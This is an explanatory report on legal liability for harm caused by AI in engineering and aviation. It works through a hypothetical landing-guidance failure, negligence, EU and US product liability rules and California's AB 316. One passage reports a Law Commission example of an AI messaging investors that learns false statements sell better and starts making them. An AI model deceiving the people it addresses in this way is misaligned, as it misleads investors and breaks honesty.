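# Liability for harm caused by AI in engineering and other safety-critical work, and the limits of technical solutions

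## What legal liability is, and who can bear it when an AI system causes harm

Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone for harm or to bear a penalty for it. When a bridge falls or an aircraft crashes, courts have established methods for identifying the person or company that owes this duty. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that party harder to identify. Software that learned its behaviour from data may have sized the bridge's beams or guided the aircraft's descent, and no court can order software to pay. A person or company has to be liable instead, and there are usually several candidates.

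In a hypothetical accident, an airliner descends at night towards an airport where a taxiway runs beside the runway. Its landing-guidance system, trained on camera images from thousands of approaches, has to find the runway and guide the autopilot to it. The airport has just installed brighter taxiway lights of a kind that rarely appears in the training images, and the system misidentifies the taxiway as the runway. The pilot notices six seconds before touchdown but pulls up too late to avoid hitting a fuel truck. The collision injures the truck's driver and eleven passengers.

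Each of the five parties has an explanation, and the explanations could all be true. The developer, which trained the model, says it told the aircraft manufacturer that unusual lighting needed more tests. The manufacturer, which built the model into the aircraft, points to the instruction in its manual for pilots to watch the runway themselves. The pilot replies that the airline taught its crews to leave the system engaged in poor visibility. The airline says it bought a certified aircraft and followed the rules for flying it. The certifying authority says it could judge only the evidence that the manufacturer submitted, which didn't cover unusual lighting.

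### Compensation, punishment and blame

The passengers' claim for hospital bills and lost wages falls under civil liability. The claimant usually has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not, and the usual remedy is compensation. Criminal liability means punishment by the state, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Regulatory sanctions come from the authority that licenses an activity, which might fine the airline or ground its fleet. Professional discipline comes from the body that admits people to a profession, and an engineer can lose the right to practise for signing something carelessly, even if nobody was injured.

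One act can lead to several kinds of liability at once. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform for England and Wales, gives the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Such a lawyer has almost certainly broken professional rules, may owe damages for negligence, and may even be punished for contempt of court.

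Criminal law is the hardest area of law to apply to AI, because most offences require a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system send unchecked messages to investors. The system learns that false statements sell better, and starts making them. The relevant English offence requires that the company knew the statements were false, or knew of the risk and took it unreasonably. Because nobody read the messages, a prosecutor may be unable to prove either. Some safety offences depend instead on the breach of a rule. In Britain, article 265 of the Air Navigation Order 2016 makes it a crime to breach aviation safety requirements, but the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) found that prosecutions were rare and the article was needlessly complicated.

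Moral responsibility is separate from legal liability. A person is morally responsible, as the term is used here, if others may fairly ask that person to answer for what happened. The airline may owe compensation for the landing accident even if everyone who worked there behaved well. An engineer at the developer who saw an odd test result and did not pursue it may deserve blame even if no court holds the engineer liable.

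### Negligence and the other routes to payment

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, where that failure caused the harm. A claimant has to establish five things, set out here as the truck driver might argue them against the manufacturer:

1. Duty: the manufacturer owed people on the ground a duty to take care.
2. Breach: it fell short of that duty, for instance by skipping the lighting tests.
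3. Factual cause: but for the skipped tests, the collision would not have happened.
4. Legal cause: harm of this sort was a reasonably foreseeable result of the breach, and no unconnected event broke the chain between them.
5. Damage: the driver suffered a loss for which courts award compensation.

Causation seems hard to prove when nobody can explain what a model did. If the developer cannot say why the system chose the taxiway, the driver may struggle to prove that more tests would have changed the outcome. The lack of an explanation helps defendants less on foreseeability, because English law does not require them to have foreseen the exact mechanism of harm, and even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. The Law Commission considers a household robot that passes every test and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers would argue that they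 could not have foreseen the injury, but it is foreseeable that a machine moving around a home with a small child in it might hurt the child. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that defence succeeds, the family may get nothing in negligence.

Under strict liability, a claimant has to show harm and its connection to the defendant, but not fault. Manufacturers face a version of it when a product is defective, which roughly means less safe than people may expect. Aviation has long relied on it. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an air carrier must compensate injured passengers without proof of fault, at least up to a set sum, and British law makes an aircraft's owner (or long-term lessee) strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground. The Commission expects in *Aviation Autonomy* that both regimes will keep working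 for aircraft without pilots. So the passengers and the driver in the landing accident have someone to claim from. An airline that has paid will then want to recover the money from the manufacturer or the developer, and that second claim usually depends on fault, defect or contract.

A contract is a set of promises that the parties chose to make. The developer and the manufacturer may have agreed in advance which of them bears the cost if the model fails, and a court will generally hold them to it. The truck driver was not a party to that agreement, so it cannot take away the driver's claim and only affects how the developer and the manufacturer divide the loss.

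An insurer pays what its customer owes, up to the limits of the policy, so someone must first decide what, if anything, the customer owes. The Law Commission warns that uncertainty about liability can make suitable insurance hard to obtain, which may stop a project from starting, or leave victims without help if it goes ahead uninsured.

### Why the system itself cannot pay

None of these routes makes the landing-guidance system itself liable. A defendant needs legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AI systems do not have it, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Whether legislatures should grant it is a separate debate. A judgment against an AI system would also be worth little, since the system owns nothing.

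An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If a human navigator had carelessly mistaken the taxiway for the runway, the driver could prove the carelessness and collect from the airline. If the navigator were software, the driver could not use that rule, at least in England. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) is a legal statement on such questions from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the reasoning that one can be vicariously liable only for a legal person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. The Taskforce found a partial substitute in duties that stay with whoever owes them, no matter who or what does the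 work, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital would probably be liable if an AI system caused the harm the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if its choice to use the system was not careless.

### The chain of parties

Someone further along the chain must therefore be liable. *Civil Liability Deriving from Artificial Intelligence Used in Air Navigation* (Pollastrelli, 2025) lists the algorithm's developer, the manufacturer, the producer, the trainer, the vendor, the owner and the user as potentially liable. For the landing accident, this report uses a simpler list and adds a data supplier.

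| Party | What it controls | What it is well placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which images go into training, and their labels | Gaps in the collection, such as missing types of lights |
| Developer | The model's design, training and first tests | Where the model performs badly in tests |
| Manufacturer | The camera, the displays, the link to the autopilot, the manual | How the model behaves inside this aircraft |
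| Airline (the operator) | Routes, crew training, when crews use the system | Complaints and near misses in service |
| Pilot (the supervisor) | The last seconds, if there is time to act | What the displays and the window show |
| Certifying authority | Whether the aircraft may fly at all | The evidence submitted to it |

Much of the difficulty is that different parties hold control and knowledge. Courts deciding whether one party owed another a duty of care consider how close the two were and who could have prevented the harm. The Law Commission gives a medical example of how these factors can point to different parties. A clinic that uses a diagnostic system can switch it off at any moment but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient, yet may have shaped the diagnosis more than anyone. In the landing accident, the airline is in the clinic's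 position, and the data supplier may have determined the outcome years earlier by photographing the wrong airports.

Long supply chains existed before AI. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the famous negligence case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, liability extended beyond the shop to the producer. AI adds more parties to the chain, with weaker ties between them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) raises the case of a business that builds an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) on a freely available model, runs it on a cloud company's computers, and harms another firm. The model's maker may have no contract with the business that built the agent and may not know that the business exists.

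The sources disagree about how greater autonomy affects liability. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. In *Aviation Autonomy*, responsibility shifts towards the operator once no remote pilot can intervene. Pollastrelli thinks greater autonomy makes it harder to hold any of the parties involved liable.

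I think these are answers to different questions.

The Commission is deciding who takes over the pilot's regulatory duties when there is no pilot. The Taskforce is predicting who will lose a negligence claim, and Pollastrelli is worried about proof. If there had been no pilot in the landing accident, all three could be right, with the airline taking over the pilot's duties and the driver's lawyers looking more closely at the developer but struggling to show why the model chose the taxiway.

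### Designed by AI, operated by AI

The landing-guidance system is AI-operated, meaning that AI makes decisions while the aircraft is in use and nobody reviews each one before it takes effect. A footbridge can be AI-designed without containing any AI. An engineer asks a program for the lightest truss that will carry the load, checks the result and signs the drawings, and a contractor builds the bridge in ordinary steel. If the bridge fails, the dispute will centre on the checking, because the bridge is a fixed object that somebody could calculate and test beforehand. An AI-operated system may make a harmful decision years after an engineer last looked at the system. Some products are both, such as an aircraft with an AI-designed wing bracket and an AI-operated landing system.

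AI-operated systems also differ in whether they keep learning after they enter service. Pollastrelli suggests that if a system goes on modifying itself and departs from its original instructions, this might break the causal link between the programmer's work and the damage.

That argument is weaker for a system whose training has ended. If the developer froze the landing model before certification, the authority assessed the same version that later crashed, and investigators can feed it the same images again. A frozen model can still surprise people. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at the board game Go, made a winning move that expert observers took for a mistake, although it was not learning during the match. But the makers of a frozen model had some chance of finding such surprises in tests. If the model instead retrained itself on each airline's flights, the airline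 would have helped to shape its behaviour, and the certificate might describe a version no longer in use.

### How unsettled the law is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, leaves open whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI. The main reasons are that harms are difficult to trace to particular design choices, especially as companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. The report discusses this problem under market failures, out of concern that companies have less reason to spend money on safety when nobody can trace the harm back to them.

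This analysis concerns the kind of models behind chatbots, and not all of it applies to aircraft. Secrecy is less of an obstacle in aviation because a manufacturer seeking certification has to show its evidence to the authority, but responsibility is spread among several parties just as it is with chatbots.

According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce accepted that opaque systems make causation hard to prove, but considered this no worse than the difficulties courts already handle in other fields. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) goes further and argues that the general law of tort, contract and crime is ready for AI as it stands, while statutes written for one technology tend to become outdated and protect the large companies that helped to shape them. The Law Commission sees a risk of "liability gaps", harms for which no person is liable, but points out that plenty of harm already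 goes uncompensated and that the real issue is whether a particular gap is acceptable.

The optimists make a good case that existing legal concepts can be applied to AI, but an injured truck driver might struggle to use them because expert evidence is expensive and the developer has trade secrets. The Taskforce's statement does not bind any court, and English judges have yet to show how they will treat such claims. The Law Commission has begun a review of product liability, and in *Aviation Autonomy* it concluded that the law on claims against designers and manufacturers should be reconsidered because of AI and automation.

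Engineers can offer recorders that log what a system did, methods that explain its outputs, calculations of who caused what, and certification before use. Any of these can supply facts or reduce accidents, but whether they can also determine who is liable is a separate question.

If the airliner had carried a perfect recorder and all five parties accepted every line of the log, they would agree that the model mistook the new lights for a runway, that nobody had tested it on such lights, and that the pilot had six seconds. They could still disagree about whether a careful pilot would have reacted sooner, whether a careful manufacturer would have run the tests, and whether carelessness should matter at all. Axios notes that a core dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their AI agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. The log would be the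 same under either rule, so a court or a legislature has to choose between them.

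## When an AI system counts as a defective product

Strict liability doesn't depend on fault, so a person injured by a product has to prove only that it was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The rule took its modern form in California in 1963, when William Greenman won his case against the maker of a power tool after a piece of wood flew out of it and hit his forehead. One argument for the rule is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers, which an injured person can't do.

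Even so, manufacturers aren't liable for every injury their products cause. Kitchen knives cut people every day, but that doesn't make them defective. Most claims depend on what counts as a defect, which is hard to decide for a trained model that works almost every time and occasionally fails for no visible reason.

The European Union has rewritten its version of the rule with AI in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market, or first enter service, after 8 December 2026.

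### Which software is a product

Lawyers used to argue about whether software was a product, because the drafters of the 1985 directive had physical goods in mind. Article 4 of the new directive settles the question by including software in its definition of a product. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union adds that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and that whoever develops one is a manufacturer. In the landing accident, the passengers could therefore claim both from the aircraft's manufacturer and from the AI developer, as the maker of a defective component. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the aircraft's design or in the aircraft manufacturer's instructions to the developer.

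Information is not a product, so the text of an e-book and bare source code fall outside the rule. Training images are harder to classify. A component can be any intangible item that goes into a product, so a set of labelled photographs might qualify, but a data supplier would argue that photographs are information.

Objects designed by AI raise a similar difficulty. A file that drives a 3D printer or a milling machine is a product, so a firm that sells a faulty AI-generated file for a wing bracket can be strictly liable if the bracket fails. A drawing that a builder reads and follows looks more like information, which isn't a product. A finished footbridge isn't a product either, because the directive covers only movable things, but the steel in it and the program that sized its beams are products.

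The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Suppose the developer had built its landing model on a vision model that a university gave away. The university would owe the passengers nothing under the directive, but a company that put the vision model into a commercial product would be liable for its defects.

### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so it does not depend on how cautious or expert a particular user is.

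Courts have to weigh all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists nine kinds. One is how the manufacturer presents the product, including its instructions. The manufacturer in the landing accident relied on a manual telling pilots to watch the runway themselves. The manual may not help much, because according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes the mistakes of people who lose concentration. The manufacturer therefore has to design for tired crews if they predictably stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

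Another circumstance is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, people may expect a product's algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. Pollastrelli's suggestion that a self-modifying system might break the causal link to its programmer would therefore give a manufacturer little defence here.

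A court also considers other products likely to be used alongside this one, which arguably include airport lights, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. An alarm meant only to warn crews about taxiways has failed in that purpose if it does not sound over one. However, a product is not defective merely because someone later sells a better one.

### Updates and later learning

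The airport installed its brighter lights after the aircraft was in service. Under the 1985 rules, the manufacturer could have argued that the model was safe when it was sold and that any defect arose later. The new directive keeps that defence for a defect such as a cracked bolt, but a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as the matter was within its control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

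No one is required to issue updates, but the manufacturer is liable if the lack of them makes the product unsafe. It can avoid liability if the airline received the update and never installed it. The wording may be disputed because the recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, while the article itself refers to safety in general. A manufacturer whose model fails under new lights will prefer the narrower reading, limited to cybersecurity.

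An airline that retrains the model on data from its own flights could become a manufacturer itself, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as one. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and either makes the product more dangerous or creates a new danger. The original manufacturer stays liable if it agreed to the retraining.

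Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but many airliners fly for more than twenty. A passenger hurt in an aircraft's eleventh year would have no claim under the directive unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period. According to the recitals, continuous learning by an AI system can count as such a modification. A model that keeps learning could therefore expose its maker to claims for much longer than one that stays fixed after release.

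### Proving the defect

The claimant still carries the burden of proof, but the directive makes it lighter in two ways. First, once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The truck driver could ask for the developer's test results on night landings. The court can also make the defendant compile new documents and present them in a form a non-specialist can follow. To protect trade secrets, it can restrict who reads the papers or attends the hearing. This will be a large change in some countries. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

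The other help is a set of presumptions, which the defendant may try to rebut.

| What the claimant can point to | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose the evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use | Defect |
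| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that makes proof excessively difficult, and a claimant can benefit from the presumption without explaining how the AI system works or why that makes the causal link hard to prove.

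How much this changes depends on the country. Many national courts require a high degree of probability, so claimants there gain a real advantage from having to show only that a defect is likely. In Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, the gain is probably small. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted the "excessive difficulties" condition in less demanding terms, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

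### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A defendant can escape liability by proving one of several facts, for instance that it never put the product on the market, or that complying with the law made the product defective. The most important defence for AI is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer can't use this defence just because it hadn't read the relevant research.

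The defence looks weak in the landing accident. The developer says it told the manufacturer that unusual lighting needed more tests, and a defect that more tests would reveal is discoverable. If nobody had thought about lighting, the manufacturer would describe the defect narrowly, as a confusion caused by one new type of lamp that did not exist when the aircraft was sold. The driver would describe it broadly, as a tendency to fail on images unlike those in training, which engineers have known about for years. The articles don't settle how broadly a court should describe a defect, though this could decide the case.

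A producer can be liable for a known risk even if nobody can eliminate it. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued in England under the law that implemented the 1985 directive. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags. The judge ruled that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that the defence for undiscoverable defects was unavailable because the risk was known. On that reasoning, a developer that knows its model fails on some landings can't use the defence just because it can't predict which ones.

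Countries may also depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether and that Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. So if an undiscoverable flaw in the same model caused a crash in each country, the victims could win under the directive in Finland but lose in Germany.

### Losses that fall outside the directive

Only individuals can claim for their own losses, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes, the destruction or corruption of data used even partly for work, or purely financial loss.

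For the landing accident, that excludes the airliner, the fuel truck and the cost of closing the runway. Or suppose an AI-operated crane in a steelworks drops its load, breaking a worker's leg, wrecking a furnace and stopping production for a month. The worker can claim under the directive, but the steel company, whose loss may be a thousand times larger, can't use it to claim for the furnace or the lost month, and can't rely on its disclosure rules or presumptions. The company has to rely on negligence or on its contract with the crane's supplier, and the contract may well cap what the supplier owes. American law is more generous to companies, which can often claim in strict liability for damage a product does to other property, though generally not for damage to the product itself. The Supreme Court rejected a claim of the latter kind in a 1986 maritime case about oil tanker turbines.

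An airline that has compensated its passengers for injuries may be able to claim under the directive, which lets somebody who has taken over an injured person's rights, by law or contract, bring that person's claim. The airline could then recover what it paid for the injuries, but it would still get nothing for its aircraft.

### Where the directive is law

The directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it in the official gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline,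 Austria's government still had no bill before parliament.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges will apply the old national law and read it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. In every country, the old rules also continue to apply to products already on the market, including nearly every airliner now flying. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the practical effect to become clear only with the first judgments, especially on when a software error justifies compensation. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) records that the European Commission formally withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive on 6 October 2025.

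### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the states disagree about what a defect is. Courts often start from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. They distinguish between a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, and a design defect, where the whole product line is unsafe. (Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.)

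Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk–utility test, a court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The 1998 Restatement adds that the claimant must show a reasonable alternative design. This is a feasible change that would have reduced the danger, and without which the product was not reasonably safe. Some states require this proof, while others treat it as one factor among several.

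California uses both tests. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, the state's Supreme Court held that a claimant could win under either. It also held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. It found that how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision was too technical for that test.

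Before applying any of these tests to AI, a court has to accept that software is a product. This is rarely a problem when the software is part of a car or an aircraft, because the vehicle is plainly a product, but the status of software supplied by itself is less certain. In *Aetna v Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated a printed approach chart for Las Vegas airport as a defective product because two of its drawings appeared to use the same scale but did not. Ten years later, the same court held that a book about wild mushrooms was not a product, even though readers had been poisoned, but it remarked that software that fails to do its job might count as a product, as the chart had.

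Recent rulings differ on whether software counts as a product. In *Rodgers v Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court decided that a program scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the app was defective. A landing-guidance model is more like the chart than the mushroom book, because pilots use it as an instrument and don't read it for its ideas.

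### One fatal error in 10 million landings

Suppose a later version of the landing model has a long record, with one fatal error per 10 million landings, while human pilots make one per 3 million. (Both figures are invented.) Over 30 million landings, the model would cause three fatal accidents and pilots would cause ten. After one of the model's accidents, the family of a dead passenger sues the manufacturer.

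| Test | What a court compares the model with | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing defect | The design the manufacturer intended | No defect |
| US consumer expectations | What ordinary passengers expect | A defect, if the judge allows this test |
| US risk–utility | A safer design that was available | Depends on the cost of the safer design |
| EU directive | The safety the public may expect | Unclear |

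The family probably can't show a manufacturing defect, because the model in the crashed aircraft is identical to every other copy. They could argue that the intended design was a model that never lands on taxiways, but by that reasoning every failure of any product would be a manufacturing defect.

Under the consumer expectations test, the outcome depends largely on how the family frames the question. Passengers expect an airliner to land on the runway, but they have no expectation about whether the failure rate should be one in 3 million or one in 10 million. A judge following *Soule* might decide that the acceptable rate is a matter for experts.

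For the risk–utility test, suppose an engineer testifies that the manufacturer could have checked the camera's answer against the aircraft's satellite position. The check would cost $2 a landing and reduce fatal accidents from four to one in every 40 million landings. If each accident costs $200 million, counting the lives lost, preventing three saves $600 million, or $15 a landing. The family has a strong case, because the manufacturer left out a $2 check that would have prevented an average of $15 in harm per landing. If the check cost $40 a landing, the family would probably lose.

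That calculation does not include the human pilots' record. The family is asking for a better model, not for the model's removal, so the manufacturer would not answer their claim by objecting that the real alternative was a human pilot, who is more than three times as dangerous. A product can improve on what came before and still lack a cheap safeguard.

Under the EU directive, the family would start with the presumption that a product is defective if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and an airliner that lands on a taxiway in ordinary weather seems comparable. The manufacturer would try to rebut the presumption with its safety record. A bottle maker could hardly do that, because people expect no bottle to explode, however rarely it happens. The manufacturer could better argue that an exploding bottle usually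 has a flaw that other bottles lack, while all copies of the model are alike. If this copy is defective, so are the rest, and the court would be condemning a system that prevents seven fatal accidents in every 30 million landings.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a finding of defect in a civil case requires the manufacturer to pay but does not by itself ground the fleet. The manufacturer could add the expected cost of three accidents to its price, and airlines might accept that price because they would no longer be paying for ten. Still, the manufacturer would be taking on costs that airlines and their insurers bore when pilots made the mistakes, and it might decide not to sell the system.

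The court would also have to choose what to compare the model with. The model is safe enough compared with the average human pilot, but not compared with perfection. If a rival's system errs once in 50 million landings, the model looks poor beside it, although the existence of a better product doesn't prove a defect. More landings would let engineers measure the error rate more precisely, but wouldn't show which of these standards the public is entitled to expect.

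Accident rates also need to be measured with care. If the model had flown only 10 million landings and had one fatal accident, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2 million to one in 400 million. A system no safer than human pilots would have a record at least that good about 15% of the time.

Averages can also hide where the errors occur. Suppose that only 1% of landings are at airports with the new taxiway lights, and that all the model's fatal errors happen there. At those airports it fails once in 100,000 landings, thirty times as often as a pilot with the usual record. In court, the manufacturer will cite the average over all airports, the family will cite the figure for the airport where their relative died, and both figures will be correct.

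British law on drones avoids this problem for people on the ground, because section 76 of the Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes aircraft owners strictly liable whether or not the aircraft is defective. If a delivery drone falls on a pedestrian, its error rate is irrelevant to the claim. The rate becomes relevant when the owner tries to recover the money from the drone's manufacturer, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a defect much as European law does. That Act covers goods, including the software inside a drone but perhaps not software sold separately.

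Courts have made choices like these for decades, with drugs and machines that help most people and harm a few. Under the American Restatement of 1965, the rabies vaccine was not defective despite the terrible side effects it could have, because the disease was almost always fatal. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), an English court compared the failure rate of metal hip joints with that of other hips available when the metal ones came onto the market. The claimants lost because they could not show that the metal hips were materially worse. The judge in the hepatitis case had compared infected blood with clean blood, even though hospitals could not then reliably supply completely clean blood.

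This is a good reply to anyone who thinks product liability law has no answer for AI. It also shows how much discretion judges have, since they compared the vaccine with the untreated disease, the hips with rival hips, and the blood with a perfect product. A judge in the landing case could cite any of the three.

AI makes it harder to show what an alternative design would have prevented. An engineer can usually explain this for a guard on a power tool. But if the family's proposed alternative is a model trained on more images of taxiway lights, nobody can be sure how it would perform until somebody trains it and runs it through millions of simulated landings, which takes the developer's data and a lot of computing power. A European court could order the developer to disclose the data, but under the directive it is doubtful whether the court could make the developer train the model.

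## Reasonable care, and who answers for a design made with AI

Strict product liability doesn't cover much of the harm AI can do, such as the damage to the steel company's furnace. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that English law probably excludes AI sold purely as software from this kind of liability. In such cases, unless a contract covers the loss, the claimant usually has to prove negligence, so the dispute is about what somebody did or failed to do.

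### What a careful developer would have foreseen

A developer is liable in negligence only for harm of a kind that it should have foreseen. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer will be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The developer of the landing model could not have predicted the exact lamp that confused it, but anyone building a system to find runways would worry that it might steer towards the wrong strip of tarmac.

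A developer that knows what its product is for can foresee harm more easily. A firm that sells a program for sizing roof beams knows who will use it and what happens if a beam is too thin, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot may not know that an engineer has asked it about a roof. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly isn't if the use was unforeseeable or had not been tested enough. That protection should shrink as engineers begin to use such models routinely, and a company that advertises its model for structural work could hardly call a structural error unforeseeable.

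An engineer can be negligent for failing to foresee a risk that the whole industry missed. Insurance Post describes a British dispute, not involving AI, over a new system for pumping water around residential tower blocks. The pipework failed, and both sides agreed that no major building services engineering firm in the country had foreseen this. The judge held that they should have foreseen it. AI developers are often in the same position because their methods are new and they have few past failures to learn from.

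### How much testing is reasonable

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Judges rarely put numbers on reasonable care, but an example with numbers helps show what careful testing might mean for a trained model. The later version of the landing model fails once in 100,000 landings at airports with the new lights, so testers would need about 300,000 landings there to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If a simulated landing costs 10 cents and a real one $20,000, the full set would cost $30,000 in a simulator and $6 billion in real flights. If an untested model had a one in ten chance of causing a $200 million accident,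 the expected loss would be $20 million. On these invented figures, a developer would be careless to skip the simulated landings, which cost far less than the expected loss, but not to skip the real ones, which cost far more.

But the simulator would have revealed nothing unless someone had thought to include the new lamps. So a claimant's lawyers will want to see the list of conditions the developer chose to test, and to know why it did or didn't include lighting.

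If the developer warned the manufacturer about unusual lighting, that helps the developer, because it passed on what it knew. It hurts the manufacturer, which has to explain why it went ahead. But the warning is also evidence that the developer foresaw the danger, and the warning was vague. A better one would have named the types of lamp, described how the model behaved under them, and advised against night landings at airports that use them until someone had run the tests.

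Operators must take care too. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists ways in which professionals can be negligent with AI, including failing to investigate a system before using it, to understand its limits, to make sure it has been tested for the task, and to keep a person watching it. A court would probably apply similar standards to an airline. If crews had reported the model drifting towards taxiways and the airline went on using it, the passengers would have a strong case against the airline. The airline would also recover less in its own claim for the wrecked aircraft, because a court can reduce the damages of a claimant who was partly at fault, and the Taskforce gives the example of a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge.

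The claimant must still show that the carelessness caused the harm. The Taskforce expects experts to help by rerunning the system with different inputs to see what changes. If that fails, English law has exceptions to the usual but-for requirement. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven*, in which workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant to have materially increased the risk. The Taskforce sees no reason why this couldn't apply to an opaque AI system, but judges have kept the exception narrow, and a claimant would be unwise to rely on it.

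### What industry custom proves

Defendants often argue that they followed common practice. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that in England, under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a professional who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of colleagues is not negligent, provided that the practice withstands logical analysis, a condition added in *Bolitho*. If many respectable engineers accept AI-generated calculations after a spot check, that would help a defendant who did the same, unless the spot check could not have caught the kind of mistake the program makes.

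In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag in adopting a sensible precaution.

Engineers have little customary practice on AI to appeal to yet. The NCSEA Foundation, which serves structural engineers in the United States, has published a sample AI policy for firms. If most firms adopt something like it, claimants will start to cite it against the firms that didn't.

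### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used AI may not defend itself by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is better known by its bill number, AB 316. The governor approved it in October 2025.

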